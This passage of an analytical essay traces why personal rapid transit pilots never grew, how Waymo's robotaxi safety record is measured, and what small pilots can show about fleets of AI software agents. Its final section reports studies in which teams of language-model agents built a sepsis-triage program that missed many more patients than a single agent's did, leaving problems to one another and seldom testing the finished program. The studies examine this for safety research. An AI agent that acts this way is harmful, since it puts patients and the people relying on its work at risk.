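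Anderson blames the growth in cost on Raytheon's decision to abandon his design. By his account, the guideway became twice as wide and twice as deep, and the vehicle's weight quadrupled. Raytheon's officials told Samuel that a four-person car was necessary to carry wheelchairs, and that the longer, wider wheelbase gave a smooth ride and met safety standards. Both accounts may be partly true. Any public line in the United States must be accessible, and Anderson's preferred car for two or three people had not been through the same process. But the need to carry wheelchairs doesn't explain all of the fourfold increase in weight.

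Potential buyers were also unwilling to go first. Gluck said authorities in Amsterdam and at Seattle-Tacoma airport were very interested but insisted they would not be the first to deploy the system. Rosemont offered to pay for the land, the stations and moving the utilities, but refused to carry any of the operating risk because only Raytheon knew how sturdy the hardware and software were. Although Burke thought the line's ridership prospects were better than ever, he feared "a lifetime of aggravation and expense" and pointed to the people mover at O'Hare, which he called an ongoing nightmare to maintain. A few years later, the authorities in the European EDICT study gave much the same reason for not ordering a system.

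On 12 October 1999 Raytheon announced $638 million in charges against earnings and said it was leaving the PRT business. Samuel put the PRT write-off at $6 million, about one per cent of that sum. Raytheon's troubles were in its other businesses, and PRT was easy to drop because it was a small project with no customer. Finishing the design for manufacture would have cost another $10 million to $20 million.

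### Masdar and Heathrow

Masdar City and Heathrow each had a working PRT line, but neither built a second, even though their planners had already taken the risk of going first.

Masdar's original plan raised the city's streets onto a deck, with people walking above and cabins running below. The cabins need no special beam, only a smooth floor that nothing else uses, so the deck served as the guideway. In 2010 the planners dropped the expansion because raising the streets across the whole city would cost too much. Nobody had found the cabins dangerous, but the deck existed partly to keep them apart from pedestrians, so part of its cost came from a safety assumption made at the start.

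Heathrow's draft spending plan for 2014 to 2019 included a second PRT line, linking the central terminals to their business car parks, but the final plan left it out because other building projects had priority. Heathrow was PRT's first customer and had about two years of its own service records, so the decision is evidence against the idea that PRT lacked only a first customer. It is weak evidence about whether a city would want PRT, since an airport has buses and car parks are a minor use for the technology.

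### Was the idea unsound from the start?

Vukan Vuchic, a professor of transportation engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Personal Rapid Transit*, published in 1996 while Raytheon was testing its cars, that PRT's small vehicles are incompatible with its expensive infrastructure. Guideways, stations and automation are worth their cost only where many people travel, while small vehicles suit places where few do. In a city centre the cabins would be too small for the demand, and in a suburb too few people would use the guideway to justify its cost.

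Rosemont fits the suburban half of this argument. Vuchic also estimates that 80 people leaving an office at lunchtime for different destinations would need about 50 vehicles within a few minutes, while Rosemont's fleet would have had about 40.

Vuchic's argument about city centres depends on headway, which his article does not discuss. At Raytheon's five seconds, a line carries only about 1,080 people an hour, and his argument plainly holds. At half a second, a line would carry ten times as many, and small cabins on a cheap guideway could compete with many rail lines if the stations could handle the traffic. Sulkin (1999), in *Personal Rapid Transit Deja Vu*, saw substantial obstacles in the size, complexity and spacing of the stations that a dense business district would need. None of the six projects got far enough to face these obstacles.

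Light Rail Now does give headways, but its numbers are too pessimistic. It doubles, for safety, the eight seconds a cabin needs to brake gently from 40 miles an hour, and gets a capacity of about 340 people an hour. But a cabin braking steadily covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time, so even the brick-wall rule requires only about four seconds, plus reaction time and the time to travel one cabin length. Raytheon's cars had already run at five-second headways.

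Anderson answers arguments like Vuchic's by saying that small vehicles make the whole system cheaper. He cites a late-1970s study for the State of Indiana that compared vehicles for 100, 60, 40, 20, 12 and 3 passengers, and reports that the total cost per passenger-mile fell as vehicles got smaller. The same kind of calculation had already put PRT cabins at $10,000 each. Only a full-size line could settle the two men's disagreement about cost, and the one attempt to build such a line ended up at several times its original price.

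### The causes compared

In the table, "main" marks a cause without which the project would probably have continued, and "part" marks a contributing cause. "Claimed" means that people close to the project blamed the cause, but there is little independent evidence for it. A dash means there is no sign of the cause. The usual list of explanations does not include the cause in the last row.

| Cause | US programme, 1974 | Hamburg, 1980 | Paris, 1987 | Rosemont, 1999 | Masdar, 2010 | Heathrow, 2010s |
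|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideway cost | – | – | – | Main | Main | – |
| Visual intrusion | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Technical failure | – | – | Claimed | – | – | – |
| Safety regulation | – | – | – | Part | – | – |
| No buyer willing to go first | – | – | – | Main | – | – |
| Lobbying by rival transit interests | Claimed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Weak demand | – | – | Claimed | Part | – | – |
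| Sponsor's budget or change of policy | Main | Main | Main | Part | Part | Main |

Some of these entries are judgement calls, and Latour would probably reject the whole column for Paris. But it would be hard to remove every entry from the last row. Sponsors usually stopped because they had less money, had different people in charge, or wanted something else more, and a project that has not yet carried a passenger has few defenders when that happens.

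Lobbying is difficult to assess because it leaves few records, and the accounts of it come from people who lost. Anderson gives other examples. In 1974 the Minnesota legislature ordered a plan for a small-vehicle system, and the Aerospace Corporation submitted a strong bid, but the local transit commission did not choose it. In Cincinnati in 1998, a committee of 20 business and planning leaders chose Anderson's own design, but the regional planning body preferred light rail. Anderson himself blames the Minnesota decision on the attraction of immediate grants for conventional systems. An agency that can get federal money for buses and trains, but none for PRT, will choose buses and trains even without lobbying.

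The empty row for visual intrusion is misleading in the other direction. The objection is untested because none of these six projects got as far as building a guideway past people's homes. Andreasson had expected the look of elevated guideways to be the main obstacle in Swedish cities, and OTA in 1975 expected objections in residential areas. Safety requirements could make guideways more intrusive. Light Rail Now points out that fire departments increasingly require walkways beside elevated tracks, wide enough for a wheelchair, which would make a slender guideway much wider. In 1980 OTA called the lack of a satisfactory way to evacuate passengers quickly the most serious deficiency in the planning of the government's remaining programme.

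Safety judgements did not decide any of the six cases, though safety standards may have increased the weight of the Rosemont system and therefore its price. Japan's CVS, which is not in the table, is the only project that a regulator may have stopped on safety grounds, and the reasons it ended are disputed. All six projects ended before anyone had to rule on whether thousands of cabins could run half a second apart over a city, so their record does not show that regulators found PRT safe.

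Planners had mostly given up short headways by then anyway. UMTA's remaining programme, advanced group rapid transit, specified 12-seat vehicles three seconds apart, or 1,200 vehicles and 14,400 seats an hour. CVS had planned the same number of seats with four-seat cabins one second apart. The larger vehicles allowed three times the gap at the same capacity, so engineers no longer had to prove that one second was safe. Passengers would have shared with strangers and stopped at up to two or three stations on the way. The budget for this safer design rose from $43.5 million to $110.9 million, but it was never built in a city either.

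## Robotaxis, a fleet that did grow, and how its safety was measured

Robotaxis now offer the trip that PRT's designers wanted, on ordinary streets. They have also grown past the stage at which every PRT project stopped, which makes them the strongest counterexample to the conclusion, drawn from PRT, that driverless pilots do not grow. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By late 2026 it had about 30 times as many vehicles as Morgantown, Rivium, Masdar, Heathrow and Suncheon combined.

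### Fleets and miles in late 2026

The best count of Waymo's fleet comes from a recall, which American manufacturers must file for any safety defect, even one fixed by a downloaded software update. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A month earlier, Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 American metropolitan areas with service.

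According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the current pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, so the total probably passed 320 million in the autumn. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September. At that rate, Californians would take about three and a half years to match the 63 million trips that Morgantown's passengers made between 1975 and 2009.

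Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The 2027 target exceeds the 17,000 cabins that planners once proposed for Gothenburg.

The other operators publish less. In the autumn of 2025, Baidu, whose Apollo Go service is the best known in China, reported about 140 million driverless kilometres (87 million miles) and service in 22 cities. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and started to remove the employees in January 2026. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Researchers cannot calculate crash rates for Tesla or Zoox because neither company publishes its driverless mileage, according to Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. Baidu publishes its mileage, but its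 crashes in China do not appear in the American reports that researchers use.

Robotaxis grew partly because they needed no track. A company's first hundred cars could carry paying passengers across much of a city. It could then add cars a few at a time with private money, without a transport authority having to buy anything.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose that crashes of a certain kind happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). If a fleet has driven n miles without such a crash, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

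e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = (ln 20) / n ≈ 3/n

The same rule gave the limit on Morgantown's injury rate.

The same rule gives the number of miles without an event needed to support a claimed rate r, which is n = 3/r. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied it to road deaths. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. At the time, the most that any developer had driven was about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016). Waymo's cars now cover that distance in less than three days.

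A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the rate takes far more driving than setting an upper limit on it. The relative random error in a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k, so measuring the rate to within 20 per cent requires a count of 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which Waymo would take 44 years to drive at its present pace.

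Less severe harms are more common, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rates. The table uses Waymo's estimates of human crash rates in the cities where it operates, except in the last row, which uses the national death rate. It assumes that each car drives about 130 miles a day, roughly Waymo's current average.

| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars | Time for Waymo's fleet |
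|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2 months | 1.5 days |
| Airbag goes off | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 5 months | 3.5 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3 years | 26 days |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 58 years | 16 months |

A pilot of 100 cars can therefore show within a year that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Showing the same for deaths would take too long to be useful, so an operator has to expand before it has that evidence or rely on another kind. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

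The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant. Past miles support a new safety claim only to the extent that the old software, streets and weather resemble the new ones. Liability insurers face this problem whenever a fleet enters a new city, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), discussed below, attempts to price it.

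### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Few fleets have clean records, so researchers normally compare crash rates. In 2025 Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo has since extended the same method to 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

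The crashes come from reports that every American operator must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. For the human benchmark, the team divided the number of passenger vehicle crashes in police records from the same counties, leaving out freeways, by the miles people drove there. It gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. For injuries, it also raised the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

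Both sides of the comparison count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100. Since Waymo counts only its own car in a collision, using the one-in-200 figure for humans would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
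|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag goes off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |

The intervals were calculated from the rounded counts using the standard exact method for rare events. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in the benchmark.

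The largest gains are at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The gain is smaller for rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. That is plausible, since even a cautious car can do little to avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver.

Two choices in the method favour Waymo. The first is an allowance for crashes that people fail to report. Without it, the reduction in injuries falls from 82 to 74 per cent. The second is to count every mile equally, although nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard. If the car drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, Waymo's injury rate per useful mile doubles, and the reduction falls from 82 to about 64 per cent. With both changes, it is about 47 per cent. The true benefit is probably well above that, because people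 do fail to report crashes.

The benefit also held up as the fleet grew. At the end of 2025, after about 171 million miles, Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 92 per cent fewer serious ones. Six months and 100 million miles later, the figures were 82 and 95 per cent. These totals pool every software version since the service began, so they don't show short-lived declines in safety, but a steady decline as the fleet grew would have shown up by now.

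### Outside checks

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not really road crashes. They kept the 22 per cent of the remaining 736 that they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent, allowing for chance alone.

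The institute's results vary more by city. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than humans in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injuries in San Francisco, but this is not directly comparable with the institute's figure, which includes crashes that only damaged property and uses data ending in 2024. Waymo's benchmark for the city is also very high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles against 1.95 in Phoenix, partly because the method gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. That adjustment is reasonable, but the size of Waymo's reported reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on it.

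Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), it found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with people driving the newest cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids, so Waymo's advantage was not limited to older cars.

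*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage data because it compares the share of each group's crashes that falls into each type. It covers every company that filed federal reports, and its results point the same way as those of the mileage studies. Waymo's own figures show the pattern, with junctions accounting for 39 per cent of the injury crashes expected of humans and 8 per cent of Waymo's. However, comparing shares does not measure how often the cars crash.

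Critics mostly accept these findings but question the benchmark, the average human driver. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. The average includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers, so a sober professional would be harder to beat. Waymo agrees that such a comparison would be useful, but says there is no public data on how many miles sober or professional drivers cover. Another limit, according to Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

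IIHS president David Harkey also said the present reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Federal crash reports exist mainly to find defects, and companies need not report how far they drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the more general point that evidence collected for one purpose may not support a stronger claim made from it later. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can check its safety record, the best in the industry, only while it continues to do so.

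### Whether the fleet can yet show fewer deaths

Waymo's cars passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but the RAND figure applies only to a record without deaths, and people have died in at least two crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck him. Waymo's software does not seem to have caused either crash, but the human benchmark includes every crash regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include both.

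The fleet had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about 0.7 per 100 million miles. The 95 per cent upper limit is about 2.3 per 100 million, twice the national death rate, so the record is consistent with a fleet much safer than human drivers or one somewhat more dangerous. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it counts people killed, not vehicles in fatal crashes, and includes rural roads and freeways.

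Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. It offers indirect evidence from a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every one when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good reason to expect fewer deaths, because speeding and drunk driving cause many of them and the software does neither. But a simulation of past human crashes cannot include new mistakes a machine might make.

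### Faults that the averages did not predict

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, showed how a new kind of mistake can appear. Days before its worst crash, it published a study of its first million driverless miles, in which its cars had 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. A million miles can support a claim about minor collisions, but a claim about serious injuries requires about 14 million.

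On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and, as programmed for such impacts, the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but probably no test had covered doing so with a person under the car.

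The way Cruise reported the crash did as much damage to the company as the crash itself. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and said the company had not initially shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that staff had played the video to officials over a poor connection without pointing out what happened after the impact. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Regulators and researchers depend on operators' reports for nearly everything they know about these crashes, so one misleading report casts doubt on the rest of the company's record.

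Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, a violation that barely shows up in crash statistics. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be about to cross. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a defect could make the cars pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta.

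Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. A year later NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had found came after the update, and on 6 November 2026 it opened a formal query into whether the remedy worked. The timing alone does not prove that the update failed, because the fleet was growing and schools had started to watch for its cars, so more reports would have come in anyway. Waymo also says it has had no school bus citations since March. But nobody has published how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus, or how often human drivers pass one, so there is no rate to compare. Injury figures also leave out illegal passes in which nobody is hurt.

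The largest failures of 2026 were on freeways, which Waymo excludes from its comparison with human drivers because its cars had driven too few miles there. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that one car on 11 April 2026, and five more on 19 April, failed to recognise closures and kept driving. According to the recall notice, the software sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards and sometimes did not recognise the construction zone. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and recalled all 3,871 vehicles that used its fifth-generation system. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in all, in Phoenix and the San Francisco area.

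*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents after freeway service resumed, between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo sent out another update. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. The DMV then barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

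Waymo's fleet had eleven incidents in about six weeks over some 23 million miles, or about one every two million miles. At that rate, a pilot of 100 cars would have had one about every five months. Its engineers might have dismissed a single case as a fluke, and after an update they would have had to wait most of a year before a lack of incidents was good evidence that the fix had worked. With Waymo's larger fleet, it was clear within days that the November update had not worked. The fleet's size helped Waymo discover the fault, but it also meant that thousands of cars on the road had it.

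Waymo decides whether a version of its software is ready from a safety case prepared before release, and uses its crash record only as a check afterwards. It approved freeway driving twice through this process, and both times the cars entered closed lanes. Public safety claims for streets were well supported by then, but the claim for freeways rested on the company's own judgement.

### When the whole fleet stops

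A crash rate per mile describes what happens to one car at a time. It says very little about correlated failures.

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm what they see. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for help at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

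A staff large enough to help a robotaxi fleet on an ordinary day can be too small when many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once a day and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. On average, the requests take less than half of one worker's time. If a power cut causes all 1,000 requests to come within the same ten minutes, 50 workers have to answer without a pause. A pilot with 20 cars could need only one worker during the same power cut.

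The dark traffic lights barely affected the crash statistics, since a stationary car seldom injures anyone, though a row of them can delay an ambulance. The same is largely true of the bad weather in May 2026, when Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas after cars had driven into flooded areas. The freeway pause came a day later (SFist, 2026). Stopping was the right decision in both cases. A taxi company with human drivers would have provided fewer rides during the floods, but it probably would not have stopped service in four cities at once.

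Software updates are another shared cause, because one release can reach every car. Waymo's fleet now has about 34 injury crashes a quarter, so an update that doubled the rate would stand out within weeks. But the fleet has only about two serious injuries a year, and an update that doubled that number would take several years to show up in the crash record.

The 3/n rule can also give a rough limit on the rate of failures that affect a whole city, if n counts years of service added up across cities instead of miles. A thousand cars in one power cut are one test of how the fleet copes with a power cut, however many miles they drive that day. By the middle of 2026, Waymo's five oldest service areas had about 15 years of public service between them, much of it with small fleets. A kind of citywide failure that never happened in those 15 years could still have a true rate as high as one every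 five years in each city, or three a year across 15 metropolitan areas. Going from 4,488 cars to 20,000 would more than quadruple the miles, but evidence about blackouts and floods would accumulate no faster in the cities Waymo already serves.

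## Fleets of software agents and what a safe pilot can show

A robotaxi company has to buy and equip more cars to enlarge its fleet, whereas a firm that uses software agents can start a thousand more copies within minutes and pay mainly for computing time. Software agents can therefore go from trial to mass use without waiting for guideways, grants and first buyers, as PRT had to, which leaves less time to collect evidence about their safety.

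### What the agents do and how widely firms use them

A software agent is usually a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a company's booking system. A person gives it a goal in ordinary words. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished. If a customer asks for a refund, an agent can look up the order and send the money instead of just explaining the policy, as a chatbot would.

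Firms increasingly run several agents together. In a common arrangement, one agent acts as manager and divides a job among the others. Each works in its own conversation and sees only what the others send it or leave in shared files. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports that coding tools now come with teams of this kind, and cites a forecast from February that Claude Code alone would write more than a fifth of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026.

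Outside programming, most firms are at an earlier stage. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. No more than 12 per cent of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, so most organisations that are scaling agents have probably moved beyond a pilot in only a few departments.

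McKinsey's respondents are also more likely to use AI than most businesses. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations used it regularly, but in the Census Bureau's latest survey only 25 per cent of American workplaces did (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Between December 2025 and May 2026 the share was between 17 and 20 per cent (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Among firms with 250 or more employees, Willison calculates that it had reached 40.7 per cent by October (2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

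The Census figures count any use of AI, including a shopkeeper asking a chatbot to write an advertisement, so the share of firms running agents must be smaller. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 66 per cent of firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Because a person in those firms normally sees the output before it has any effect, their experience with AI is limited evidence about agents that act with nobody checking.

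### What a clean pilot leaves open

Suppose a company gives an agent 3,000 customer requests during a pilot and finds no failures. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 failures in the next million requests. To support a claim of no more than ten failures in a million, the company would need 300,000 requests without a failure.

A software company can collect such a record more easily than a car company because it can run agents on copies of its systems, where mistakes hurt nobody. It may be able to afford 300,000 trial runs of a single agent doing short tasks, but that many runs of a team would cost much more. Paliskara and colleagues needed about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to run 74 team scenarios once each. At that rate, 300,000 team runs would take about 14 trillion tokens.

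The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. A car crash is hard to miss, but a refund for the wrong amount looks like any other refund. If reviewers recognise only a share d of the failures, the limit becomes

r = 3 / (n × d)

With d at one half, 3,000 apparently clean tasks support a limit of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1.

People also watch an agent more closely in a pilot than afterwards. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 widely used agents by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and elsewhere, grades autonomy from level 1 to level 5. It found that people set up business agents at levels 1 and 2, but the agents often run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, when events such as an incoming email start them without human involvement. If a supervisor quietly corrects an agent's mistakes during the trial, the clean record reflects the work of both.

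### Failures with a shared cause

The 3/n rule treats failures as independent, but failures with a shared cause are correlated. If 10,000 agents each have a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, about 10 fail each day, give or take 3. If a single shared fault causes every failure, the average is still 10 a day, but all 10,000 fail together on 0.1 per cent of days and none fail on the rest.

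Most real fleets would lie between these extremes. With n agents, a failure probability p and a correlation ρ between any two agents' failures, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

√( n p (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) ρ) )

| Correlation between two agents' failures | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
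| 1 (one shared fault) | 10 | 316 |

A correlation of 0.01 between agents' failures would be almost impossible to detect by watching two agents, yet it makes the standard deviation of the fleet's daily total ten times as large. The increase is this large because the formula multiplies the correlation by (n − 1), the number of other agents each agent can fail with, which is in the thousands for a large fleet. In a pilot of ten agents, the same correlation raises the standard deviation by only about 4 per cent.

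A perfect record can even be more likely when agents share a fault than when they fail independently. If the 10,000 agents failed independently, a day without a failure would come about once in 22,000 days, but if they shared one fault, nearly every day would be perfect. A perfect day from a large fleet is therefore good evidence that independent failures are rare, but almost no evidence about shared ones. The evidence on shared failures depends on how many separate days, software versions and outside conditions the pilot covered. A fault that appears on one day in 100 would stay hidden through a 20-day pilot 82 per cent of the time, however many agents took part.

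Agents' behavior can have several shared causes. Copies of one agent share a model and usually instructions and updates. They may also read the same information and draw the same conclusion. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared how people and agents chose routes after the same warning. The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, while many people took it. Of the 240 participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. The paper attributes this to identical models reacting to identical information, and suggests that people may have spread out because their habits differed.

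*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of shared input more cleanly. The experimenters gave the nine agents in each group either the same number or nine different numbers, and the agents chose between services with limited room. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same set of numbers, and agents picked each service at nearly the same rate. But the groups with different numbers completed more requests because their members did not all crowd into one service. Testing one agent at a time would have shown almost no difference between the conditions.

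### Teams that act less safely than one agent

Agents working as a team can also fail because of how they divide the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which one manager split the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times.

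In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both. The test group had 28 cases among 100 patients, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the rest costs $1,445 per patient.

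With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did, which meant about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm that had tested Mythos Preview only on the news task would have had no warning of the large gap on the medical one.

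Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer agent worked on its own part. Teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. A single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than a team, averaged over the models. That advantage shrank to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

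Adding reviewers, even ones told to look for safety problems, did not reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to have the manager write a short document stating the safety requirements and to make one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the safety score by 32 points over the ordinary team. The document alone raised it by 15 points, apparently by making each agent more cautious, since the agents still did not test more often.

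The experiment is limited because every model came from one company and another Claude model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts. The researchers also designed the goals to conflict, so the results show how teams resolve a forced trade-off, not how often ordinary teams cause harm. In the sepsis task, many teams never ran the complete program and so did not know what they had chosen, which weakens the argument that a team that saves money has merely chosen differently.

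The agents' habit of staying within their assigned parts is also reasonable in itself. An agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it disagreed would cause different problems, and Paliskara and colleagues observed something close to this.

### Agents that serve different people

In the experiments, each agent worked for a different person, and all the agents drew on one limited resource. The researchers compared this arrangement with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs each, and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

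| Shared resource | Measure | Claude Opus 5: coordinator / team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
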